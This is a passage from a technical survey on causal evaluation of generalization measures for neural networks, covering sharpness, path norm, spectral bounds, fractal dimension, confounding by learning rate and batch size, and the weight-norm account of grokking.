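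To reduce this problem, Jiang and colleagues also compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting. For setting *i*, they fix the other six, compute τ among the three networks that remain, and average over all 3⁶ = 729 ways of fixing the others. The result is ψᵢ. The overall score is the mean over the seven settings:

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

They illustrate the difference with an imaginary measure that orders networks perfectly by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11. Deeper networks in their collection had smaller gaps so consistently that ordering by depth gives a ψ of 0.909 when only depth varies. The other six values are close to zero, so the average is roughly a seventh of that. The τ is higher because two networks picked at random from the pooled data differ in depth two times out of three, so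 depth affects most of the comparisons.

Ψ fixes six settings while the seventh varies, so the seventh can still confound the comparison. In the invented table, the ψ for learning rate would be 1, although sharpness has no relation to error at either rate. A high Ψ makes it unlikely that a measure merely tracks one or two settings, but each setting could still change the measure and the gap through separate mechanisms. Jiang and colleagues call Ψ only a small step towards a causal answer.

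### Results for the spectral bound, path norm and sharpness

| Measure | τ | Ψ | ψ, depth | ψ, learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.665 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.049 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.762 |
| Depth alone (imaginary) | 0.362 | 0.11 | 0.909 | about 0 |

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to the true gaps and scored the noisy gaps as if they were a measure, which gave a Ψ of 0.487.

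The *spectral bound* from learning theory depends mainly on the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. In theory, a larger product allows a larger gap, but in these networks a larger bound went with a smaller gap, whichever of the seven settings was varied.

Depth accounts for much of the pooled correlation. Jiang and colleagues also scored the product of spectral norms by itself, and a variant that takes the *d*th root of the product, where *d* is the number of layers, and multiplies it by *d*. Both measures put networks of equal depth in the same order, so their ψ values are identical for the six settings other than depth. But ψ for depth changes from −0.909 to 0.909, and the pooled correlation τ changes from −0.559 to 0.102.

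The path norm's τ is barely higher than that of depth alone. It does better on Ψ, and its ψ is positive for every setting, though close to zero for learning rate. This fits Zhang and Louis's finding that changing the learning rate can reverse the path norm's trend.

The best measure was a form of sharpness close to the adaptive sharpness described earlier. Jiang and colleagues looked for the largest weight changes, relative to the size of each weight, that kept the training error at or below 10%, and took the inverse. This measure had a higher Ψ than the true gap with noise added. The result held when they repeated the experiment five times, and on a second dataset of photographed house numbers (SVHN), where Ψ was 0.517. The next section covers later studies that found settings in which sharpness does not track generalization.

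### Conditional mutual information

Their other test is closer to what the confounder diagram calls for. Pick two networks at random. Let *V*_μ record which has the larger measure and *V*_g which has the larger gap. Let *U*_S be the values, in both networks, of some chosen set *S* of settings. The conditional mutual information is

*I*(*V*_μ; *V*_g | *U*_S) = Σ_u p(*u*) Σ p(*V*_μ, *V*_g | *u*) log { p(*V*_μ, *V*_g | *u*) / [p(*V*_μ | *u*) p(*V*_g | *u*)] }

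where the inner sum runs over the four possible combinations of *V*_μ and *V*_g. If we already know the settings in *S*, this is how much the measure adds to our knowledge of which network has the larger gap. Jiang and colleagues divide it by the uncertainty that remains about *V*_g given those settings, so 0 means that the measure adds nothing and 1 that it removes all remaining doubt.

| Measure | Knowing no settings | Knowing depth | Share lost |
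|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | 0.219 | 0.081 | 63% |
| Path norm | 0.103 | 0.032 | 69% |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.174 | 0.142 | 18% |

The spectral bound comes first in the left-hand column because mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship, so a reliably wrong measure is as informative as a reliably right one. Conditioning on the depth of both networks removes almost two-thirds of the spectral bound's information, but less than a fifth of the information in sharpness.

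For each measure, Jiang and colleagues then conditioned on whichever set of up to two settings reduced its information most. The remaining information was 0.054 for sharpness, 0.036 for the spectral bound and 0.024 for the path norm. For comparison, it was 0.050 for the true gap with 5 percentage points of noise and less than 0.001 for a random measure.

They conditioned on at most two settings at once, partly because of the computation required. They also could not have conditioned on all seven, since each full combination has only one network, which leaves nothing to compare it with. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that if depth, dropout and learning rate all confound a measure, the third can still create a correlation after conditioning on any two. The 0.054 for sharpness could therefore still come from confounding.

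The causal reading also depends on Jiang and colleagues' stated assumption that settings influence generalization only by changing some measure of the network. Even if that is true, the measure may not be among the 40 they tried.

### When holding depth fixed reverses the trend

Conditioning can do more than weaken a correlation. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) analysed about 150 image classifiers released by the organisers of a contest on predicting generalization. The classifiers were divided into groups, and those in the same group had the same depth and differed only in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

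One part of the collection had 54 networks trained on house numbers. Across all 54, networks with smaller spectral norms were more accurate, as the theory predicts. Among networks of equal depth, those with smaller spectral norms were less accurate, with one possible exception that Martin and Mahoney attribute to overtraining. The trend also reversed for a second measure, which describes the shape of the distribution of a weight matrix's eigenvalues. Lower values went with higher accuracy at each depth, but with lower accuracy overall. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Neither trend reversed in the other part of the collection, which had 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

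The pooled trend would mislead someone tuning the weight decay of a network whose depth is already decided. Martin and Mahoney did not use the contest's causal score, which resembled that of Jiang and colleagues, because a single aggregate number would have hidden the reversal.

### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging in general. They think a theory of generalization should be judged by its weakest prediction, so a measure proposed to explain generalization should predict well in every setting under study.

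They define an *environment* as two combinations of settings that differ in exactly one, for example a depth of 2 against a depth of 3 with everything else equal. They trained ten seeds of each combination, which gives 100 pairs per environment, and computed the *sign-error*:

sign-error = ½ × average of [1 − sign(*g*′ − *g*) · sign(μ′ − μ)]

The sign-error is 0 if the measure always orders the pair correctly, 1 if it never does, and 0.5 if it orders the pair at random. The average sign-error corresponds to (1 − Ψ)/2, so sharpness, with a Ψ of 0.516, has an average of 0.24. A measure could get that average by being wrong about a quarter of the time in every environment, or by being always right in about three-quarters of environments and always wrong in the rest. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore report the largest sign-error in any environment.

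They applied this to 24 measures and 10,000 training runs, which covered five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training set sizes and two datasets. The largest sign-error was 1 for every measure, meaning that each measure had at least one environment in which it predicted the wrong direction for every pair of seeds.

Many comparisons were too noisy to use. A test set of 10,000 images only estimates a network's true error, so a small difference between two gaps may be chance. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore counted a pair only if its gaps differed by at least about 2 percentage points. This filter left 328 of the 4,000 environments in which width varied, because width hardly changed the gap in such large networks.

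Jiang and colleagues had no such filter, and their results suggest that it would have mattered. When they added 2 points of noise to the true gaps, ψ was 0.717 for depth but only 0.360 for width.

Judging a measure by its worst case is harsh, since one failure among hundreds of environments gives it the lowest possible grade. Dziugaite and colleagues use the worst case mainly to find where a measure fails. For example, one flatness measure failed on many changes of depth, nearly all of them on CIFAR-10. On the house-number dataset alone, the path norm ordered networks correctly in every environment where depth varied. Most measures handled changes in training set size well, and norm-based measures did best on changes of learning rate.

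A measure can also fail this test even if it has a causal effect on error. Suppose that lower sharpness reduces error, but adding layers raises sharpness and reduces error much more through a different mechanism. The sign-error for that change of depth would be 1. This would show that sharpness does not account for the whole difference in error between the two networks, but it would not rule out that sharpness has some effect.

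Nakai and colleagues computed both kinds of score for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on blurred, noisy or other degraded images. In one architecture, several measures with good average scores did no better than chance when the learning rate changed, but were much more reliable when weight decay changed. Averaging across architectures also hid differences. Measures of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy had a Ψ of 0.355 in that architecture and below 0.1 in the other two. For choosing a learning rate, the useful evidence about a measure is therefore its sign-errors for learning rate in the architecture to be trained.

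### A worked case: the fractal dimension of training

After a network has fitted its training data, SGD keeps making small changes to the weights. Recording the weights after every step gives a cloud of points in the space of all possible weights. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the lower the *fractal dimension* of this cloud, the smaller the generalization gap. The paper supported this with a mathematical bound and correlations across several datasets and optimisers.

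To estimate the dimension, we draw *n* points from the cloud, join them up with the shortest possible tree of straight lines, and see how the tree's total length grows with *n*. If the points lie along a line segment, the length stays about the same however many we add. If they fill a square, it grows like √*n*. In general it grows like *n* to the power (*d* − 1)/*d*, where *d* is the dimension. So if a plot of log length against log *n* has slope *m*, the estimate is

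*d* = 1/(1 − *m*)

A slope of 0 gives a dimension of 1, and a slope of ½ gives a dimension of 2.

The learning rate is a likely confounder here, because it controls how far the weights move at each step and so affects the geometry of the cloud. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues tested this in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024). They reused a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes from an earlier study by Dupuis and colleagues. For handwritten digits (MNIST), the learning rates ran from 0.005 to 0.1 and the batch sizes from 32 to 256. They trained networks from ten seeds for each of the 36 combinations, continued for 5,000 steps after each network had classified every training image correctly, and computed the dimension from those steps.

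In a five-layer network, the rank correlation between dimension and gap was 0.67, in line with the theory. But the learning rate divided by the batch size, which is known before training starts, had a correlation of −0.95 with the gap.

The dimension also had a Ψ of 0.73, higher than its τ of 0.50, which illustrates the weakness of Ψ. The grid varied only two settings, so half of Ψ comes from comparing networks with different learning rates, and those comparisons cannot reveal confounding by the learning rate.

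#### Removing the learning rate

Tan and colleagues used *partial correlation* to take out the effect of the learning rate. They predicted the dimension from the learning rate, predicted the gap from the learning rate, and correlated what was left over from each prediction. For a single confounder *Z* and linear predictions, this is the same as

*r*_XY·Z = (*r*_XY − *r*_XZ *r*_YZ) / √[(1 − *r*_XZ²)(1 − *r*_YZ²)]

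In the invented table, the correlation between sharpness and error is 0.85. If we code the low learning rate as 1 and the high one as 0, learning rate has a correlation of 0.88 with sharpness and 0.97 with error. The product of those two is also 0.85, so the partial correlation between sharpness and error, controlling for learning rate, is zero.

Tan and colleagues did this separately for each batch size, with 60 networks in each. They also ran a second test, based on conditional mutual information, which uses individual networks instead of pairs. To see how large a value could arise by chance, they shuffled the results among networks with the same learning rate and batch size and recomputed the conditional mutual information. These are the results for the five-layer network on digits. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no association remained.

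| Batch size | Partial correlation | p, partial correlation | p, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.63 | below 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 76 | −0.08 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 121 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 166 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 211 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

At five of the six batch sizes, the correlation is much weaker than the original. At a batch size of 32 it is almost unchanged, but the second test showed no clear association at that size.

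The two tests can disagree for at least two reasons. Partial correlation removes only the linear effect of the learning rate, so if dimension and gap follow a similar curve as the rate rises, their residuals will correlate even when the two are unrelated at any given rate. The shuffling test avoids that problem, but with only ten networks in each group, it may miss a real association. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

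#### Where an association remains

The learning rate does not explain all of the correlation. In a seven-layer network trained on the same digits, the partial correlation was 0.81 at a batch size of 32 and 0.68 at 76, and it weakened at larger batch sizes. Tan and colleagues also tried a version of the dimension that measures the distance between two sets of weights by how differently they perform on the training examples. With this version, the partial correlation in the seven-layer network was significant at all six batch sizes, ranging from 0.30 to 0.82.

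On a regression task, predicting Californian house prices, several associations remained but had the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts. For the seven-layer network, the loss-based dimension had a pooled correlation of 0.67 with the gap. After controlling for the learning rate, the correlation was −0.82 at a batch size of 200. The shuffling test also found an association in most of the housing cases. A significant result in such a test therefore supports the theory only if the association has the predicted sign.

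#### Changing the starting weights

Tan and colleagues then changed how the networks were initialized, which the grid had kept the same. They trained networks on random labels until the networks had memorized them, then trained from those weights on the correct labels. This method, known as *adversarial initialization*, produces networks that fit the training data but generalize poorly. They compared these networks with ordinary ones trained with the same learning rate and batch size.

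If the dimension tracks generalization, it should be higher in the networks that started from bad weights. Both versions of the dimension were lower in the five-layer network on digits and in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In AlexNet, an older and larger image classifier, both were higher, as predicted. Tan and colleagues could not find a pattern that separates the successes from the failures. In a further experiment, they varied the width of a convolutional network, with three seeds per width, and neither version followed the generalization gap as the network got wider.

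None of this contradicts the mathematical bound. The bound has a second term, for how much the path of the weights depends on the particular training data, and nobody knows how to estimate it well. If that term is large, the bound can hold even when the dimension predicts the gap poorly. Tan and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation.

*Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) notes that the fractal bounds do not apply to training in discrete steps, which is how all real training works. It proposes related measures with higher average values of Kendall's coefficient within settings. The original dimension reached 0.73 on this kind of score, so the new measures also need to be tested at fixed learning rates.

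### What conditioning can miss

**A non-significant result does not show independence.** Tan and colleagues accept that dimension and gap are independent given the learning rate when the p-value is above 0.05. At a batch size of 211, the partial correlation was 0.22 across 60 networks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.45. That range includes zero, but also associations large enough to matter. It excludes the original 0.67, so the safe conclusion is that the learning rate accounts for much of the correlation at that batch size. Running many such tests also produces some significant results by chance, as discussed in a later section.

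The test has no power if the settings determine the internal quantity. In the networks of Jiang and colleagues, the number of weights depends only on depth and width, so its mutual information with generalization is zero once we condition on both. This would be true even if the number of weights were the sole cause of good generalization. Under full-dataset gradient descent, the learning rate η nearly determines sharpness, which hovers around 2/η. Fixing the learning rate therefore leaves little variation in sharpness to correlate with generalization.

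So a researcher should report how much the quantity still varies after conditioning. In the invented table, 23% of the variance in sharpness lies within the two learning rates and the rest between them. If that figure were 1%, a correlation of zero within each rate would mean little, because most of the remaining variation could be measurement error. Even if the variation between seeds is large, it may differ in kind from the variation that the learning rate produces, and only the variation from the learning rate bears on why a high learning rate helps.

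Researchers can condition only on settings that were recorded. People who download networks from public collections often lack details of how those networks were trained, as Martin and Mahoney note. A setting that never varied cannot confound the comparison, but the result may hold only at that one value. Tan and colleagues started every network in their grid from ordinary random weights, so they had to train new networks to find the failures with adversarial initialization.

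## Finding settings in which sharpness and generalization separate

When the learning rate nearly determines sharpness, networks trained at the same learning rate have similar sharpness, which leaves little to compare. A researcher can instead look for a change in training that lowers sharpness and check whether test error also falls. They can also start with a change that lowers test error and check whether it reduces sharpness.

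If a change lowers sharpness but not error, lowering sharpness was not enough to reduce error in that setting. The change may also have increased error in some other way, cancelling a real benefit from lower sharpness, but this becomes less likely as unrelated changes give the same result. If error falls while sharpness stays the same, something other than sharpness reduced the error, though sharpness could still matter in other settings.

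### Large batches and sharp minima

Large batches let many processors share each training step, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them were less accurate on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) investigated why in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks on images or speech, using either 256 examples per batch or a tenth of the training set, with five random starts for each. Every run continued until the loss stopped improving.

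They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss within a small box around the final weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss. These are four of the six networks (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes):

| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
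| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 9 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy averaged over 98% throughout, so a poor fit to the training data does not explain the difference. Keskar and colleagues wrote that the worse generalization was "due to the fact that large-batch methods tend to converge to sharp minimizers".

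However, each comparison varied only the batch size, which could have affected sharpness and accuracy separately. Larger batches also mean fewer weight updates, with one pass through CIFAR-10 taking about 195 updates at a batch size of 256 and only ten at 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. The title of *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) suggests the same remedy. The survey also describes training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. This required raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after starting training at a lower rate.

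Another candidate explanation is how far the weights move during training. Keskar and colleagues found that small-batch training moved them 3 to 10 times farther from their starting point than large-batch training did. They also tried starting with small batches and switching to large ones. When they switched late enough, the final network was both flatter and more accurate. But a later switch also meant more small-batch updates, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the flatness or the additional updates improved accuracy.

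Their attempts to improve large-batch training are more informative. With data augmentation, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. Its large-batch sharpness was 469, about half the earlier value but roughly fifty times that of the small-batch network trained without augmentation. Taking several steps on each batch while penalising large moves raised the speech network's large-batch accuracy from 59.5% to 61.9%, and its sharpness tripled from 311 to 928.

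Keskar and colleagues saw these remedies as incomplete because the minima stayed sharp. But if sharpness caused the accuracy gap, closing the gap should have required much flatter minima.

### Five changes to training

Kaur and colleagues looked for such separations, measuring sharpness by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λ_max. Most of their tests used VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The dropout test used a small fully connected network on FashionMNIST.

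| Change in training | λ_max | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batch size 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batch size 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together | falls | about the same |
| Stronger sharpness penalty, batch size 100 | falls | rises |
| Stronger sharpness penalty, batch size 5,000 | falls | flat or slightly lower |
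| Very high dropout | falls | falls |
| Batch normalization added, high learning rate | about the same | rises |

They stopped every run at 99% training accuracy, which matters here because a network that has not fitted its training data can be flat because it has learned little. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 lowered sharpness further, but accuracy fell from 0.807 to 0.609, which the paper attributes to a failure to converge. A case like this is weak evidence about flat solutions in general.

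#### Learning rate

At a batch size of 100, higher learning rates gave flatter and more accurate networks. At a batch size of 5,000, the sharpness λ_max stayed close to 2/η, the limit set by the learning rate η. Sharpness therefore kept falling as the learning rate rose, but accuracy stopped improving beyond some point. At intermediate batch sizes, higher learning rates still reduced sharpness, but their benefit to accuracy gradually faded.

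The results at batch size 100 could not show that flatness causes better generalization, because only the learning rate varied, and anything else that changed with it would have fitted the data equally well. They would still have looked like good evidence for that claim. There was a known reason for large steps to end in flat regions and an old intuition that flat regions generalize, and flatness and generalization improved together in these networks.

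In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) built a classification task with 16 features, any one of which was enough to give the right answer. Networks that started with a low learning rate used all the features about equally and generalized poorly. Those that started just above the highest rate at which training converges relied mainly on a few features and generalized better. In image classifiers, starting in the same range increased reliance on medium-scale detail. Learning rate could therefore improve accuracy by changing which features a network learns. As with sharpness, the learning rate could also affect feature use and accuracy separately, but these results show that feature use is a serious alternative explanation.

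Kaur and colleagues compared small-batch and large-batch networks with similar values of λ_max to check whether flatness helps only once λ_max falls below a level that the large-batch networks never reached. The small-batch networks were much more accurate, so batch size must affect accuracy at least partly by a route other than λ_max.

#### Learning rate and batch size together

When batches are small, practitioners can usually multiply the learning rate and the batch size by the same factor without losing accuracy. Kaur and colleagues kept the ratio of batch size to learning rate at 20,000, using pairs such as a batch size of 100 with a learning rate of 0.005, or 500 with 0.025. Accuracy was similar across pairs, but λ_max was lower at higher learning rates. They found the same pattern at other ratios and in a 32-layer residual network.

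This result is the hardest to explain away because, if flattening helped, raising the batch size would have to do almost exactly the same amount of harm at every ratio.

#### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret and colleagues proposed *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) in 2020 as a way to seek flat solutions directly. Instead of the loss *L* at the current weights *w*, it aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ:

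max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(*w* + ε)

At a minimum of the loss and for small ρ, this is approximately *L*(*w*) + ½ρ²λ_max, so a larger ρ penalizes sharpness more. Finding the true maximum takes a lot of computation, so in practice the algorithm takes one step uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

At a batch size of 100, a larger ρ lowered λ_max and raised accuracy. At 5,000, it still lowered λ_max, but accuracy stayed flat or dropped slightly. Kaur and colleagues saw this pattern at two learning rates, with four seeds each, and again in the residual network. Neither architecture had normalization layers. In a VGG-11 with batch normalization, SAM did improve accuracy at both batch sizes, but this result comes from a single seed.

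#### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout rates of up to 20% improved accuracy slightly. Higher rates kept lowering λ_max but eventually hurt accuracy. Networks with 70% dropout were flatter than those with 10%, but less accurate. This test is weaker than the others because losing most of its units at every step handicaps a network, which could outweigh any benefit from flatness.

Adding batch normalization, which standardizes activations over the current batch, made VGG-11 more accurate at high learning rates and less accurate at low ones. λ_max hardly changed for most learning rates, so it cannot account for these gains and losses. But adding normalization also changes the architecture, which alters the effect of a given change in the weights. Equal values of λ_max with and without normalization may therefore not mean equal sensitivity.

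Together, the tests show that lowering λ_max is not enough to improve generalization, even among networks that ordinary training produces, though it may help in some cases. Kaur and colleagues limit their conclusion to λ_max and don't rule out other measures of flatness. This gap matters because λ_max fails the rescaling test.

### Transformers, fine-tuning and shifted data

Andriushchenko and colleagues closed part of that gap by using adaptive sharpness, which passes the rescaling test. They stated in advance two hypotheses that would count as success. The *strong hypothesis* is that sharpness correlates highly with generalization, which would suggest a possible causal link. The *weak hypothesis* is that the flattest networks generalize well, so flatness might be sufficient for good generalization but not necessary. The weak hypothesis allows for sharp networks that generalize well, like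 those Dinh and colleagues built by hand.

They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data. One group was 56 vision transformers (transformers that classify images) trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness without the correction for output scale correlated negatively with error, so the flattest networks tended to do worst. With the correction, sharpness separated the networks into two clusters, depending on whether training had randomly switched off units or layers. The clusters did not differ consistently in error, and neither hypothesis held.

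These networks had not fully fitted their training data, so their sharpness partly reflected the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of 1% or less. Sharpness and test error correlated strongly among residual networks trained with the same image alterations. But across all the residual networks, the rank correlation was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same image alterations.

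Within each group, however, networks trained at higher learning rates were flatter. The strong correlation among similar residual networks may therefore come from the learning rate.

Fine-tuning provides a clearer test because a high learning rate can do harm in that setting. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Nearly all had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On *shifted data*, such as sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects, the sharper versions did consistently better.

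When CLIP was fine-tuned, higher learning rates again went with lower sharpness, but also with higher error on shifted data. This is probably because large steps overwrite features that CLIP learned from a much bigger dataset and that help with unusual images. When a model is trained from scratch, a higher learning rate often reduces error. The correlation between sharpness and error therefore changes sign with the effect of the learning rate, as the confounder diagram predicts. The mediator diagram would fit only if flatness helped in one setting and hurt in the other.

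The last group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with the same training settings to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their seed and had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On sentences designed to defeat shortcuts such as matching words, their error rates in one category ranged from about 45% to 95%. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) reports that sharpness did track the generalization gap in two networks as the batch size changed, but batch size is a training setting and so a possible confounder.

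### Does the success of sharpness-aware minimization rescue the explanation?

Sharpness-aware minimization often improves generalization, and any account of sharpness has to explain that. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) reports that the method raised the accuracy of a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 from 72.6% to 74.9%, averaged over five runs, and that of a wider network from 81.5% to 83.6%. The method is designed to find flat solutions, so its success is better evidence that flatness helps generalization than a correlation across learning rates.

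But SAM changes the whole course of training, and lower sharpness is only one of its effects. In Kaur and colleagues' large-batch runs, it kept lowering λ_max after the benefit to generalization had disappeared. Zhang and colleagues also tested Eigen-SAM, a variant that targets λ_max more directly. On CIFAR-100, it did no better than ordinary SAM in any of three networks, and in the wide network it did worse (82.8% accuracy against 83.6%). This result is only suggestive, because the comparison does not give the λ_max that each method reached.

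Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that penalising a quantity during training may improve a network even if the quantity does not predict which of many trained networks will generalize best. For instance, penalising the size of the weights often helps, although rescaling can change their size without changing the network's outputs. A penalty's success is therefore a good reason to use it, but weaker evidence that the quantity explains differences between networks trained without the penalty.

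### Rényi sharpness

Zhang and colleagues think that earlier measures failed because they summarised curvature badly. They propose measuring how *unevenly* a layer's curvature is spread over different directions. They divide each eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian by the sum of all of them, which gives shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on that add up to 1. Rényi sharpness is the negative of the Rényi entropy of those shares:

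−*H*_α = −[1/(1 − α)] log Σ *p*ᵢ^α

The order α determines how much weight the largest shares get. With α = 2, a layer with four eigenvalues has a Rényi sharpness of −1.39 whether they are all 1 or all 100. If they are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the sharpness is −0.06, which counts as much sharper.

The measure depends only on each direction's share of the curvature, so it passes the rescaling test for individual layers, though the proof does not cover multiplying the network's outputs. A layer can have enormous curvature in every direction and still count as flat, which is far from the original concept of flatness. A strong correlation between this measure and generalization would therefore support a claim about the unevenness of curvature, but not the older claim about λ_max.

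Zhang and colleagues report that their measure correlates more strongly with the generalization gap than any of the measures they compared it with, on several image datasets and architectures. But they produced the networks by varying the learning rate, the optimiser and the weight decay, all of which can act as confounders. A correlation across the whole collection may therefore reflect these settings, which is the problem that conditioning was meant to solve.

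They also tried several values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation. This favours the new measure, although they also searched over 13 radii for two of the rival measures. They give a rule for choosing between values of α above and below 1, based on the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, and the best value agreed with the rule in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A cleaner test would fix α by that rule and then compute the correlation on new networks, separately at each learning rate.

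A definition of sharpness that works well on one dataset may fail on another. Andriushchenko and colleagues show why with a simple network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on. For a suitable scaling of the weight changes, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. A network with coefficients (1, 0, 0) has a sum of 1 and a largest value of 1, while one with coefficients (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a sum of 1.5 and a largest value of 0.5. The first is therefore flatter on average, but the second is flatter in the worst case. The sum is the better guide to generalization if the correct answer depends on only a few inputs, and the largest value is better if it depends on all of them about equally.

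### Sharpness combined with complexity

Cheng and colleagues tested the older idea that sharpness predicts generalization only in combination with some measure of the network's complexity. They tried 16 pairs of measures on collections of at least 24 networks, all with a training loss of 0.01 or less. For each pair of measures, they took every two networks where one was lower on both measures, and counted how often that network had the *larger* generalization gap. They call this the contradiction rate, and lower is better.

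Their most consistent pairs combined two ingredients. *Finite-scale sharpness* measures how much the loss rises when large changes are made to the weights, for example random noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. The *function norm* is the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of images. In a 13-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Measure | Contradiction rate | Variance in gap explained (R²) |
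|---|---|---|
| λ_max, adjusted for weight size | 63.6% | 0.00 |
| Finite-scale sharpness (average) | 21.2% | 0.82 |
| Function norm | 24.1% | 0.30 |
| Finite-scale sharpness and function norm | 2.8% | 0.97 |

This is consistent with Kaur and colleagues' conclusion about λ_max, which did worse than chance here even after the correction for rescaling. It is also reasonable evidence that large changes to the weights reveal something that curvature at a single point does not.

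The drop in the contradiction rate from over 20% to 2.8% overstates the benefit of combining the measures, because the combined score leaves out every pair of networks on which the two disagree. Suppose two measures each order 80% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so the combined contradiction rate is 4/68, or about 6%, even though neither measure has improved. The rise in R² from 0.82 to 0.97 is better evidence that the second measure adds information.

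The function norm may be associated with the generalization gap partly because Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss. Multiplying a network's output scores by a constant greater than one leaves its error rate unchanged but increases the loss on confident mistakes, so it can raise the test loss along with the function norm. Repeating the analysis with error rates would show how much of the association depends on output scale.

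The collections also mixed learning rates, batch sizes, weight decays and momentum values, so the pair could be tracking these hyperparameters. The result has an exception in a wide residual network without normalization, where no pair had a contradiction rate below 27.7%, hardly better than the 29.1% for function norm alone. Cheng and colleagues use "explain" to mean a consistent association across trained networks, which is a claim about prediction, and the evidence for it is good in most of the settings they tried.

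A causal claim for finite-scale sharpness would have to hold under the changes that separated λ_max from accuracy. When the learning rate and batch size rise together and accuracy stays the same, finite-scale sharpness should stay about the same too, provided that complexity also stays about the same. In large-batch training without normalization, finite-scale sharpness should stop falling at the learning rate where accuracy stops improving.

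## Changing the loss function and the optimiser: weight norm and delayed generalization

Changing the learning rate and batch size separated sharpness from accuracy. Researchers have tested the *weight norm* the same way, but here the most informative changes are to the loss function and the optimiser. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and it is a popular explanation of why some small networks generalize long after they have fitted their training data.

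### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues discovered and named this delay in *Grokking* (2022). Their networks had to fill in missing entries in tables such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of that table. Training accuracy became almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose above chance before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect.

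The delay grows as the training set shrinks. On a table of combined permutations, with 25% to 30% of the entries available for training, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried. They used it in most of their experiments, but trained the million-step network without it.

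### The weight-norm explanation

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposed that networks generalize best within a limited range of weight norms. A network below this range cannot fit its training data, while above it many choices of weights fit the training data but do badly on new data. A network that starts above the range soon reaches one of these bad solutions. The gradient of the training loss is then close to zero, so the weights change mainly through weight decay, which reduces the norm slowly.

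Each step of weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηγ, where η is the learning rate and γ the strength of the decay. If nothing else moves the weights, shrinking the norm from *w*₀ to *w*_c takes about

ln(*w*₀/*w*_c) / (ηγ) steps.

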